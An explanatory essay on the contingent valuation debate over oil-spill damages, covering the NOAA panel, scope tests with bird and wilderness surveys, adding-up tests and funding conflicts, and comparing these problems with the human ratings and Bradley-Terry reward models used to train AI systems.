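# When stated preferences fail as a training signal for AI systems

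## What was the contingent valuation dispute, and why does it bear on training AI?

Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a money value on things that nobody buys or sells, such as clean air or an unspoiled coast. Interviewers describe a change, such as a program to prevent oil spills, and ask respondents what they would pay to have it. According to the OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, the method was first applied in 1963, and by 2011 a bibliography of it had more than 7,500 entries from over 130 countries. Since 1989, when an oil tanker ran aground in Alaska, economists have disagreed, often bitterly, about whether the answers measure anything.

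The dispute matters for AI because developers also ask people what they want and treat the replies as a measurement. They collect ratings of their systems' answers, count approval clicks and sometimes survey the public about how AI should behave. Economists have had more than thirty years to study how reliable such replies are when no other evidence can confirm them.

### The terms, by way of one oil spill

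In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, releasing over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and fouling 1,300 miles of shoreline (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao 2012, *From Exxon to BP*).

Some of the harm could be estimated from market data. A fisherman's loss is roughly the missing catch times the price of fish, and a motel's loss shows in its accounts. Economists can also estimate what a visit is worth to vacationers from what they spend to get there. All of these are examples of *revealed preference*, which is what an observer infers people want from what they do. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) cites an estimate of this kind by Hausman, Leonard and McFadden, which put the direct losses from missed recreation in the Sound at about $4 million.

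But many people who would never go to Alaska still minded what had happened there. *Passive-use value*, or existence value, is the value people place on something they never use, such as a remote coast staying clean. It is hard to measure because people who lose it do nothing differently afterwards. They leave "neither obvious nor even subtle behavioral trails" (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993, *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*), so the only way to measure it is to ask them. A *stated preference* is what people say they want or would choose, in a survey, a rating or a written request. Contingent valuation is the best-known way of collecting stated preferences in dollars.

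An interviewer can ask the dollar question in two ways. *Willingness to pay* is the most a person would give up to obtain a good or prevent a loss, and *willingness to accept* is the least they would take as compensation for going without the good or bearing the loss. Willingness to accept is the right measure for a spill that has already happened, because the public had a clean coast and lost it. But nearly all practitioners ask what people would pay to prevent a similar spill in future, because they expect respondents to name unrealistic sums if asked about compensation.

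The two questions can give very different answers. *State of Ohio v. United States Department of the Interior*, available on Justia, cites a study of goose-hunting licenses that produced a total of $293,000 when it measured what hunters would pay and $1,411,000 when it measured what they would sell for. Critics count such gaps against the method. Carson replies that economic theory predicts a wide gap for a public good that nothing on the market can replace, and that similar gaps appear in real transactions. The reply seems sound to the extent that a gap alone does not show that respondents are making things up, but the analyst's choice of question can still increase the damages several times over.

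### From the Ohio ruling to the NOAA panel

US law had already let the public claim compensation for damage of this sort. The Superfund law of 1980 made those who release hazardous substances liable to state and federal trustees for harm to natural resources, and in 1986 the Department of the Interior issued rules for assessing that harm. The rules, which also covered oil, favored polluters by setting damages at the cost of restoring the resource or the value of its lost uses, whichever was less, and by letting trustees count existence value only where they could not determine any use value.

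Ten states and three environmental organizations sued to raise the sums, while a chemical trade association, a manufacturer and a utility sued to lower them. *Natural Resource Damages* (2011) records that the federal appeals court in Washington heard argument on February 22, 1989, a month before the Exxon Valdez spill, and ruled on July 14. The judges gave the example of a spill that kills a colony of fur seals and ruins a seabird habitat. Under Interior's rule, the public could claim only about $15 a pelt and the sale price of comparable land, even if restoring the colony cost far more. The court struck down the "lesser of" rule and the ranking that put market prices first. It held that existence values might represent passive use, but they "nonetheless reflect utility derived by humans from a resource."

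The industry petitioners had also attacked contingent valuation itself. They called it speculative and untested, and said that people who never have to pay will overstate what they would pay. They pointed to a survey that valued whooping cranes at $109 million counting only Texans and at $1.58 billion counting the whole country. The court answered that better questions could correct overstatement, and that damages under the statute were supposed to be larger when a loss affected more people. It let the method stand as a "best available procedure." Under the same law, an assessment that follows Interior's rules is presumed accurate, so a defendant who disliked a survey's result would have to rebut it. That is a large part of why both sides were about to spend money on research.

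Alaska had commissioned a survey soon after the spill. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) reported the results to the state's Attorney General. The six-person team included the economist Michael Hanemann and the survey researcher Stanley Presser. Their questionnaire was 39 pages long, with another 14 pages of maps and photographs. They estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill, several hundred times the recreation estimate. By Carson's account, his side shared the results with Exxon, and a settlement of about $3 billion followed. The match is limited evidence that the estimate was accurate, because about $2 billion of the settlement was Exxon's spending on response and restoration, which the survey did not measure, and because the settlement spared both sides a trial in which the use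 of contingent valuation would have been a major issue.

Exxon, with the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, commissioned a consulting firm to test the reliability of contingent valuation, and presented the studies at a conference in Washington in April 1992. Overall, the studies found the method unreliable. Critics have since most often quoted the result that people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000.

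The federal government now had to take a position, because the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to write new rules for assessing spill damage. NOAA appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The other members were Edward Leamer, Paul Portney, Roy Radner and the survey researcher Howard Schuman. The panel reported on January 11, 1993.

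People on both sides have paraphrased the panel's verdict loosely. The panel concluded that a contingent valuation study can yield figures "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" for assessing damages, including lost passive-use values. The panel meant that a survey gives judges and juries a benchmark to weigh against other evidence, but does not fix the damages within narrow limits.

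The verdict held only for studies that followed strict guidelines, which called for personal interviews, a yes-or-no vote on paying a stated sum, and forceful reminders of what else the money could buy. A study did not have to meet every guideline in full, but one serious departure could be enough to suggest it was unreliable, and the survey's designers bore the burden of proof. The panel also accepted much of the critics' case, finding that hypothetical questions tend to overstate willingness to pay and that no mechanical correction seemed possible. But it rejected the claim that the surveys contain no useful information.

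### Is some number better than no number?

The argument continued after the panel. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published debates on it in 1994 and again in 2012, after the 2010 blowout of BP's Deepwater Horizon well had made lawyers face the same question again.

In 1994 Portney, who had sat on the panel, introduced the exchange by explaining why economists should care about it. Hanemann, of the Alaska team, defended the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation*. Diamond and Hausman (1994) argued against it in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* They said that no market outcome exists with which to compare a stated value for a distant coast, so the answers must be judged by whether they are consistent with one another. In particular, the value of a whole should equal the value of its parts, properly added up. Diamond and Hausman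 knew of no survey that had passed such a test. Defenders blamed poor surveys, but Diamond and Hausman thought better surveys were unlikely to help, because respondents had no prior value for a survey to find.

Other defenders at the time put the burden of proof on the critics. They argued that if lost passive-use value is a real loss, it should in principle be counted, and that the difficulty of measuring it justifies leaving it out only if the surveys perform very badly.

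By 2012 the positions had moved further apart. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, wrote that he had been merely dubious about the method in 1994, and that Diamond, who had thought it hopeless, had been right. He thought three old problems remained unsolved: overstatement in hypothetical answers, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and answers that fail to reflect how much of the good is on offer. He wrote that respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly." He thought the surveys "should have zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solved these problems.

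Carson held that the big questions of the early 1990s had either been resolved in the method's favor or turned out to concern quirks that people also show in shops. He thought that respondents who believe the survey may influence the government, and that they will have to pay if the program goes ahead, have the same reason to answer truthfully as voters in a binding referendum. Kling and her coauthors reviewed the research from between the two spills. Carson cites them as finding that survey answers compare well with actual votes on ballot measures, and the environmental economist John Whitehead, who read a draft, thought their appraisal very balanced. Whitehead and three colleagues also wrote a reply to Hausman. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013) argues that the debate is still open and that dismissing the method is unwarranted.

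Whether a contingent valuation estimate is better than no estimate depends partly on what happens without one. Carson pointed out that a regulator who leaves a harm out of the calculation has in effect valued it at zero, and one who forbids the harm outright has in effect given it infinite value. Diamond and Hausman, by contrast, wrote that Congress would decide in either case, and that the only choice was whether it did so after a survey or without one. For spills, Hausman pointed to habitat equivalency analysis, in which trustees work out what spending would restore the environment. Carson objected that this method is not directly tied to what the public has lost. Taken to the extreme, he argued, it would let restored prairie in Nebraska make up for the loss of all the wetlands of San Francisco Bay.

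Carson is more convincing on this point, since every alternative to a survey also puts some value on the coast, if only tacitly. But if Diamond and Hausman are right that respondents have no preference to report, a survey result only looks like a measurement, and a court might do better with an openly acknowledged guess. The Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018) raises the possibility, in discussing the later case, that survey designers lean toward the sum the legal process would have reached anyway. If the two sums agree, it is unclear what purpose the survey served. The case for using a survey's number therefore depends on evidence that the answers behave as real preferences would.

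### Who paid for the evidence

Much of that evidence came from people paid by interested parties. Alaska paid for the survey that found a very large loss, and Exxon paid for the studies that found the method unsound. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a paper from Carson's side, lists Diamond, Hausman, Daniel Kahneman and Daniel McFadden among those who testified before the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson discloses decades of work for government agencies, including leading the economic side of the Exxon Valdez assessment. NOAA also had a stake in the method, because it claims damages for the public after spills and has paid for research on the method as part of that work.

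The pattern returned after Deepwater Horizon. Whitehead (2024) reports in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that BP funded work critical of contingent valuation by the economists Desvousges, Mathews and Train, while he was a consultant to the State of Florida. He recalls that some researchers with Exxon funding had seemed fairly optimistic about contingent valuation before 1989 and were extremely negative afterwards. He also recalls that when he presented a dissertation suggesting that existence values might be too high, someone remarked that he ought to be working for Exxon. These are the recollections of a party to the dispute, and Carson offers firmer evidence. He found that published studies comparing survey values with values inferred from behavior cluster in two groups, one where the two values nearly agree and one where the survey value is far higher, and he warns that either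 camp can cherry-pick. This doesn't refute any particular result, but it is a reason to trust experiments that outsiders have repeated over any single study from either camp.

### How people's wishes reach an AI system

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to continue text. This does not teach it which of many possible answers people would like best, so developers add further training stages that incorporate human wishes in four ways.

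Developers write principles for how a system should behave, as OpenAI did in its 2024 Model Spec, and sometimes ask the public what the principles should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Of the four routes, this one is most like a contingent valuation survey, because people say in general terms what they would want, before any particular case comes up.

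A second source is paid comparison. A *rater* is a person who compares or scores AI responses for use in training or evaluation. The rater sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one, following instructions that outsiders seldom get to read. In *Lecture 8* of a course on these training methods, Lambert says a typical contract for this data costs around $500,000, and much of the early batches is thrown away while the buyer works out what it wants. In early work at Anthropic, raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one response. Nearly all developers then discard how strongly the rater preferred a response and keep only which one won.

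Ordinary users supply judgments too. Many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side and asks for a choice. Developers can also log what users do without asking them anything, such as whether a programmer keeps the suggested code, whether a user rephrases a question and tries again, and whether she comes back the next day. Only these records are revealed preference. Ratings and side-by-side choices are stated preferences, like the survey answers in the contingent valuation dispute, because a user who clicks is giving an opinion of a response.

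To train on judgments of this kind, developers usually need a number. A *reward model* is a model trained to predict raters' judgments; it takes a request and a response and gives the response a score. The raters, however, supplied only choices between pairs. The bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same request. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

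P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point for A gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters in fact made. The reward model then stands in for the raters. The AI system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training pushes the system toward whatever scores well, over far more responses than any group of people could read.

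The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing and the scale has no natural zero. Its unit is not a dollar or anything else that a person gives up. A one-point lead for response A means only that raters would pick it about 73 times in 100. Lambert notes that this single scale combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. The usual justification for a single score is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that people choose as if maximizing one number if their preferences are complete, consistent and meet certain other conditions. Lambert thinks that essentially none of those conditions hold for raters. Diamond and Hausman said something similar about people who answer questions on oil spills.

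In both fields, investigators also have nothing to check the result against. A company that surveys demand for a new product can check its estimate once the product goes on sale, but no sale will show what a clean Prince William Sound was worth to people who never saw it. AI developers are better off in mathematics and programming, where a machine can often test the answer. For the rest, such as deciding which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder, they turn to preferences, which Lambert calls "what we reach for when there is no right answer." They can set aside some comparisons and measure how often the reward model agrees with the raters, but this tests only the model. Arrow and colleagues faced the same problem and concluded that internal consistency was the least they could demand. Investigators can test for it by comparing people's answers with one another, starting with whether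 people offer to pay more when they would get more.

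## Do stated values rise when more is on offer?

People who want something should be willing to pay at least as much for more of it as for less. A *scope test* checks whether survey answers follow this rule, usually by comparing what one group of respondents would pay for a larger amount of a good with what another group would pay for a smaller amount. Arrow and Solow's panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage.

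The suspicion that surveys fail the test goes back to a 1984 workshop, where the psychologist Daniel Kahneman presented a graph from a short telephone survey in Toronto. People there seemed willing to pay only slightly more to look after all the lakes in Ontario than just those in Muskoka, a small part of the province. The example became famous, and textbooks repeated it as fact. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, read a difference of about 50 percent off the graph and found that Kahneman had never published a statistical test of the claim. Kahneman may still have been right about surveys in general, but the evidence has to come from other experiments.

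### Three ways of offering more

Researchers have offered respondents "more" in three ways, and much of the early quarrel came from running them together under the name of embedding.

The simplest design varies the quantity of a single good, so that one group hears about 2,000 birds and another about 200,000. A researcher can also use nested lists of different goods, asking one group about rescue equipment and another about a disaster program that includes rescue equipment and other things. For both designs, economic theory predicts only that the larger offer should be worth at least as much as the smaller one. How much more it is worth depends on people's tastes.

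The remaining design keeps the good the same and changes where it comes in the questioning. Some respondents value the good alone. Others first put a price on a large package that includes it, then say how much of that sum they would assign to the good. If people value a good differently alone than as part of a larger good, the difference is called an *embedding effect*. Economists expect this effect because someone who has hypothetically bought the rest of the package has less money left and less need for another similar item.

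### Birds and wilderness

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay for a program to keep migratory waterfowl from dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states. The survey had three versions, which differed only in whether the program would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The team, which Exxon had hired, chose these numbers to match the range of deaths in real spills, from hundreds of birds in a New Jersey pipeline leak to perhaps 250,000 after the Exxon Valdez. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Taken literally, these averages mean that the first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each and the other 198,000 about 0.004 cents each.

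Defenders object to the questionnaire's wording, which also described the three amounts as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Respondents who thought in percentages had little reason to tell the two smaller programs apart. This is a fair explanation of why respondents offered no more for 20,000 birds than for 2,000, but it explains the result for 200,000 less well. Even if respondents took "less than 1%" to mean almost 1%, the largest program would still have seemed about twice as big as the middle one, and the average offer rose by only 13%.

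Carson also objects that shoppers filled in the forms by themselves, that many of them were young, and that their answers bore little relation to anything else the researchers knew about them. A few very large offers also distorted the averages. After trimming these offers, he found a statistically significant rise of about $8.50 for each additional percent of the population saved, on a base of about $47. But the trimmed averages still did not rise at every step, and he concedes that anyone who accepts a quick mall survey as a valid test should probably count this study as evidence for the critics.

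David Schkade and John Payne then gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud in front of an interviewer. The average offers were $84, $62 and $122, and Schkade and Payne reported no significant effect. Carson replied that their test ignored the order of the three quantities of birds, which wastes information when the groups are this small. With a test that used the order, the rise was significant. He also removed the six largest offers, and the averages became $38, $45 and $61. He is right about the statistics, but choosing the test and dropping outliers after seeing the data makes it easier to find a hoped-for result. Even then, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by only 58 percent.

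In another Exxon-sponsored study, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups about protecting three wilderness areas in the Rocky Mountain states, of 1.3 million, 1.0 million and 0.7 million acres. They found no significant difference in what people offered. Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a line to the same answers and found that offers did rise with acreage, by about $42 for every million acres. They also pointed to a comparison within the study that showed a clear increase. Respondents offered $28.54 on average to protect the largest of the three areas, Selway-Bitterroot, and $78.90 to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region. But Selway-Bitterroot has only about a tenth of the total acreage, so at $42 per million acres the whole set should have been worth more than $500. Respondents clearly valued 57 areas more than one, but acreage alone can't explain both results.

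Carson's stronger evidence comes from other people's surveys. Diamond and Hausman had written in 1994 that they knew of no quantitative tests apart from Exxon's and Kahneman's. Carson listed more than thirty studies since 1984 in which separate groups offered significantly different sums for different amounts of a good, and he thought passive-use value was important in 19 of them. He blames most failures of this kind of test on small samples, hasty interviews and implausible scenarios. In Kentucky, for example, people offered less to preserve all of the state's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them, probably because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. People may also assume that a program described as smaller would protect just as much. If the government buys a habitat that shelters five endangered species and says it will protect two, a sensible respondent may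 conclude that it will protect all five.

A study of Mono Lake in California is the best illustration that respondents can consider what they would get. Michael Hanemann had interviewers ask people to value three successive rises in the water level. People valued the second rise more than the first, and the third far less than either. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone pillars, called tufa towers. People who simply offered more for more water would not have valued the third rise so much less.

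These results refute the claim that survey respondents cannot respond to scope. They do not show how often surveys fail, because Carson's list includes only studies that found an effect, and it counts results that would arise by chance up to one time in ten.

### Parts and wholes

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, used nested lists of goods and compared how people valued a good on its own with how they valued it as a share of a larger package. In a short telephone survey, one group valued a broad package of environmental services, then said how much of their offer should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that portion should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third valued only the rescue equipment and personnel. The average offers were as follows.

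| Good | Group that began with environmental services (66 people) | Group that began with disaster preparedness (78 people) | Group that valued only rescue equipment (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 | $151.60 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

The three groups' opening offers were $136, $152 and $123, so people who were asked about everything offered hardly more than people who were asked about one item. The stated value of the same rescue equipment fell from $123 to $14 as more items were listed before it.

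Carson accepts the fall as ordinary economics but disputes the reading of the opening offers. The people who valued "environmental services" were not told that the phrase covered disaster preparedness, which the next group heard described at length. Vague promises of broad improvement also make respondents doubt that they will get much. When it was clear that one good included the other, as with disaster preparedness and rescue equipment, the larger good had a higher average and twice the median, at $50 against $25. His reply weakens the experiment as a scope test, but anyone who wants to know what rescue equipment is worth must still choose among three answers.

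Kemp and Maxwell (1993), working for Exxon, found a much larger fall in *Exploring a Budget Context for Contingent Valuation Estimates*. Respondents who considered a program against oil spills by itself valued it at $85, while those who worked down to it from a broad set of public programs valued it at $0.29. Income limits can hardly explain this, since $85 is a small part of a household's budget. Substitutes might, because a person who has just paid for better schools, safer streets and cleaner air may not care much about one more program. Carson points to theoretical work by Flores suggesting that such large effects should be the rule. But even if both answers are rational, they differ by a factor of nearly 300, and a court would have to decide which other programs the public should have had in mind.

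Diamond proposed a test that allows for substitutes and income. An *adding-up test* checks that the value of a whole equals the value of one part plus the value of the rest once that part is provided. For two goods, A and B,

V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B, when A is already provided and paid for)

Suppose a woman would pay at most $60 to have a river cleaned, $50 to have a nearby lake cleaned, and $80 for both. The separate values add up to $110, but she has not contradicted herself, since she may care less about the lake once she has a clean river to swim in. The test is to ask her what she would pay for the lake after the river is clean and she is $60 poorer. The answer has to be $20. Because $60 is the most she would pay for the river, paying it leaves her exactly as well off as she is today. Paying $80 for both also leaves her as well off as today, so the most she would pay to add the lake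 is the $20 difference. If she says $50, at least one of her answers is wrong.

The $20 already reflects diminishing value, substitutes and a limited income, so none of them can explain a failure of the equality. In a real survey the equality is only approximate, because the researcher has to name one cost for everybody instead of charging each person the most she would pay. Diamond still expected the two sides to be "almost exactly the same".

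The test needs an extra group of respondents who are told that the first part is already settled. Most researchers never recruited one. Kahneman and Knetsch's figures cannot be tested this way, because nobody asked people who already had the rescue equipment what the rest of disaster preparedness was worth to them. Diamond tried to make up for the missing group in the bird study by using theory to derive how much the offers should have risen. Carson answers that the derivation holds only if people value keeping a number of birds from dying in oil the same as adding that number of birds to the population, and most people probably don't.

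### How much more is enough?

A scope effect can be statistically significant and still too small to be plausible. Significance means that a difference that large would rarely arise by chance if the true difference were zero, and with enough respondents even a one-dollar difference will be significant. The same is true of any large set of judgments, including the ratings that AI developers buy.

Whether an effect is big enough is a separate question, and one way to approach it is to compare proportions. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, proposes *scope elasticity* for this purpose. If V₁ and V₂ are the stated values of amounts Q₁ and Q₂,

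scope elasticity = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to the amount, and an elasticity of 0 means that it does not rise at all. For the birds in the mall survey, ln(88/80) is 0.095 and ln(200,000/2,000) is 4.6, so the elasticity is about 0.02. At that rate, doubling the number of birds raises the average offer by 1.4 percent.

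One of the significant results on Carson's list comes from his study with Robert Mitchell of drinking water in Herrin, a small town in southern Illinois. The water contained trihalomethanes, which form when chlorine reacts with organic matter and carry a small health risk. Interviewers used a specially designed risk ladder to explain the size of the risk. When the risk reduction on offer rose about 600-fold, the amount residents said they would pay rose fourfold, an elasticity of about 0.22.

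| Comparison | Amount multiplied by | Value multiplied by | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, mall survey | 100 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, six largest offers removed | 100 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Drinking-water risk | 600 | 4 | 0.22 |
| One wilderness area and all 57, by acreage | 10 | 2.8 | 0.44 |

The drinking-water answers pass a scope test, but the implied price per unit of risk is 150 times higher for the smallest risk than for the largest. A regulator could therefore justify or reject the same filter depending on which version of the question she used. Limited budgets explain some of this gap, since few households could pay 600 times as much for a risk 600 times larger, but it is hard to see why they would pay only four times as much. Carson's general reply is that people find small risks hard to grasp and that clearer surveys get better answers. This is plausible,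 but it means that the stated figure partly measures how well people understood the question.

Defenders and critics of the method have not agreed on how high the elasticity must be to pass. Whitehead reports that a book of critical studies, nearly all funded by BP, treats 0.20 as the lowest plausible elasticity, an assumption he calls questionable. The drinking-water study just meets that minimum.

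It is also hard to decide how to measure the amount on offer. In *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) report what they describe as the first survey to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. It concerned DDT and PCB contamination off Southern California. Some respondents voted on a plan to speed the recovery of two kinds of fish from 15 years to 5. Others voted on a plan for the same fish plus bald eagles and peregrine falcons, with recovery taking 5 years instead of 50. The lower-bound average values were $34.02 and $63.24, and the larger plan got significantly more votes at every tax amount. If the amount is the number of species, it doubled, and the elasticity is 0.89. If it is the number of species multiplied by the years saved, which were 45 instead of 10, it rose ninefold, and the elasticity is 0.28.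 Neither calculation allows for the possibility that Californians care more about eagles than about fish. The survey shows that stated values rise for a much larger program, but not whether they rise enough.

### A count, a test and an error

Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, sorted studies with scope tests into those that passed, those that failed and those with mixed results. Little more than a third passed. Much of the apparent conflict with Carson's list of successes comes from different rules for classifying studies. Carson included a study if it contained a significant effect, even if another comparison in the same study showed none, while the 2012 paper classified such a study as mixed.

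The count included some of Whitehead's papers, and he thinks the sorting is superficial. He and his coauthors submitted one paper with an analysis showing which statistical models produced a scope effect and which did not. A referee called this "nonsense" and the editor agreed, so they published only one model, and the paper counted as a pass. Another of their papers kept the full analysis and was counted as mixed. His experience suggests that the count partly measured how much researchers disclosed, but also that some of the passes were less solid than they looked.

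The more important finding in 2012 was that the great majority of the studies gave no way to judge whether the effect was large enough. Desvousges and colleagues thought that only three did. They focused on a 2009 survey about pollution in Oklahoma's Illinois River system and Tenkiller Lake, which found a significant scope effect that they considered too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who ran the survey, say in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics misinterpreted their work and that the criticism is therefore invalid. Their survey had two versions, and they deny that it can be treated as an adding-up test, which needs three.

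The critics Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) then ran their own test, reported in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*. They adapted the Oklahoma questionnaire and gave it to 980 people online. One group voted on the whole package of improvements, and four other groups each voted on one part of it. Each respondent saw a single cost between $10 and $405 and voted yes or no. From the share of yes votes at each cost, the researchers calculated a cautious average value of $200 for the whole package and $187, $97, $144 and $181 for the parts. The parts added up to about $610, three times the value of the whole. The researchers concluded that either the respondents had not answered truthfully or their real preferences did not fit standard economic theory.

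Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"*, raises two objections. One is about the survey's design. Desvousges and colleagues describe their parts as increments, each starting where the last one stopped, but Whitehead says the survey never explicitly told respondents that the earlier parts were already in place and that they had paid for them. If that is right, people valued each part more or less alone, and the parts should add up to more than the whole, like the river and the lake at $110.

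This objection is good in principle, but the numbers make it less plausible. People valued the first part at $187 and the whole at $200, so once the first part was in place, the other three together would have to be worth only $13. Yet people who saw those parts separately valued each at $97 or more. For the objection to hold, the four parts would have to be very close substitutes. An outsider could not easily tell people with such preferences from people who offer about the same amount for any improvement to a lake.

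Whitehead's other objection is that the data are poor. Support for a program should fall as its cost rises, but among those who voted on the whole package, it was 61 percent at $45 and 69 percent at $80. At $405, the highest cost, most of the programs still got yes votes from more than a third of respondents, so the data don't show how high the cost could go before support ran out. The respondents came from a cheap online panel of people who had volunteered for surveys. After weighting the sample to match the population, Whitehead found no reliable relation between the cost of the whole package and the vote. He also estimated the values in three other ways, and reported that in two of them the gap between the value of the whole and the sum of the parts was not statistically significant.

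Whitehead published a version of the comment in 2020, and Desvousges and colleagues replied with a list of twelve mistakes. In 2024 he admitted to one. He had checked whether the confidence intervals for the whole and for the sum of the parts overlapped, and had concluded from the overlap that the difference was not significant. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, as he had taught undergraduates for years. He called the error embarrassing and said he had also used the wrong kind of interval. With a better kind, the interval for the value of the whole package ran from $234 to $2,062. The sum of the parts by the same method was $1,114, which is inside that range, so he maintained that the data do not fail the test.

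An interval that wide would fit almost any answer, so passing the test is weak evidence. In all three of Whitehead's 2017 estimates, the values of the parts still added up to between 1.7 and 2.6 times the value of the whole. His criticism of the data is convincing, but it implies that the 2015 survey supports neither side very well. He also says that laboratory experiments have had trouble getting people's values for ordinary market goods to add up. If so, a failure may result from how people value things rather than from the survey method, which was one of the critics' own two readings. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, expect flat answers because they think people are using dollar amounts to express an attitude rather than a price.

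### Deepwater Horizon

The most careful scope test followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout. NOAA and the other trustees for the Gulf of Mexico commissioned a survey that took more than three years to develop, and the team included several researchers who had worked on the Alaska study. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face. They described the damage, said another spill would happen within 15 years, and asked the adults to vote on a program to prevent the same damage at a stated one-time tax of between $15 and $435.

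Each respondent was randomly given one of two lists of damage. The shorter list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer list added bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Support fell with each increase in the tax, from 58 to 28 percent for the longer list. At each of the five tax amounts, support was 2 to 6 percentage points higher for the longer list than for the shorter one. The lower-bound average value was $136 per household for the shorter list and $153 for the longer. Multiplying $153 by 113 million households gives the headline figure of $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the reasoning behind that sum is confidential.

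The team reported that formal tests confirmed both patterns in the votes. The evidence for a gap in average value is weaker. Going by the published figures, the $17 gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between samples. That is enough to pass a test for an increase only, but not quite enough to pass a test for a difference in either direction. Since there were more than 3,600 respondents, the likely reason is a small effect rather than a small sample.

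The added injuries raised the value by $17, or an eighth, which comes to about $1.9 billion across the country. Whether that is too little for dolphins, turtles and corals depends on how people see a spill. If they mainly want to prevent the next one, they may regard the longer list as a fuller account of the same disaster, and the increase is reasonable. If they care about each kind of animal in its own right, it looks low. The animals have no common unit, so there is no elasticity to calculate. An adding-up test would need a group that valued the dolphins, turtles and corals with the marshes and birds already safe, and the survey had no such group. Whitehead doubts the test would be easy to run even with generous funding, because respondents would have to imagine a program that had already happened and a tax they had already paid.

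## Do the answers express preferences, attitudes or moral judgments?

Scope tests can show that answers respond weakly to quantity, but not why. Economists who run contingent valuation surveys assume that a respondent compares two situations, one in which the program goes ahead and her household has less money, and one in which nothing changes. She agrees to pay if she prefers the first. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, call this the purchase model. If it is right, odd answers are measurement errors that better surveys should reduce. Critics of the model think that respondents are instead expressing a feeling, buying moral satisfaction, forming a preference on the spot, or judging what would be right.

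### A feeling on a dollar scale

Psychologists use the word *attitude* for a tendency to view something favorably or unfavorably. Attitudes vary in strength, but they are not amounts of money. To see whether dollar answers behave like attitudes, Kahneman and Ritov gave 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short headlines about 37 public problems. These ranged from the burning of rain forests to the decline of Spanish moss, a plant that grows on trees in the South. Some visitors said how much they would contribute to a proposed remedy through a voluntary entry on their tax form. Others rated their support for government action, the satisfaction they would expect from contributing, or the importance of the problem.

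The researchers then ranked the problems by the average answer on each measure. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with | Payment | Political support | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political support | 0.84 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | |
| Personal satisfaction (19 problems only) | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Payment rankings from randomly redrawn samples correlated only 0.87 with each other, so a correlation of 0.84 with another measure is about as high as possible. The visitors who rated importance had not seen the remedies, yet their ranking resembled the payment ranking. This suggests that people were mostly reacting to the problem and not to what their money would buy.

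Kahneman and colleagues later put the idea as a formula. If X is a person's answer,

X = A + S + e

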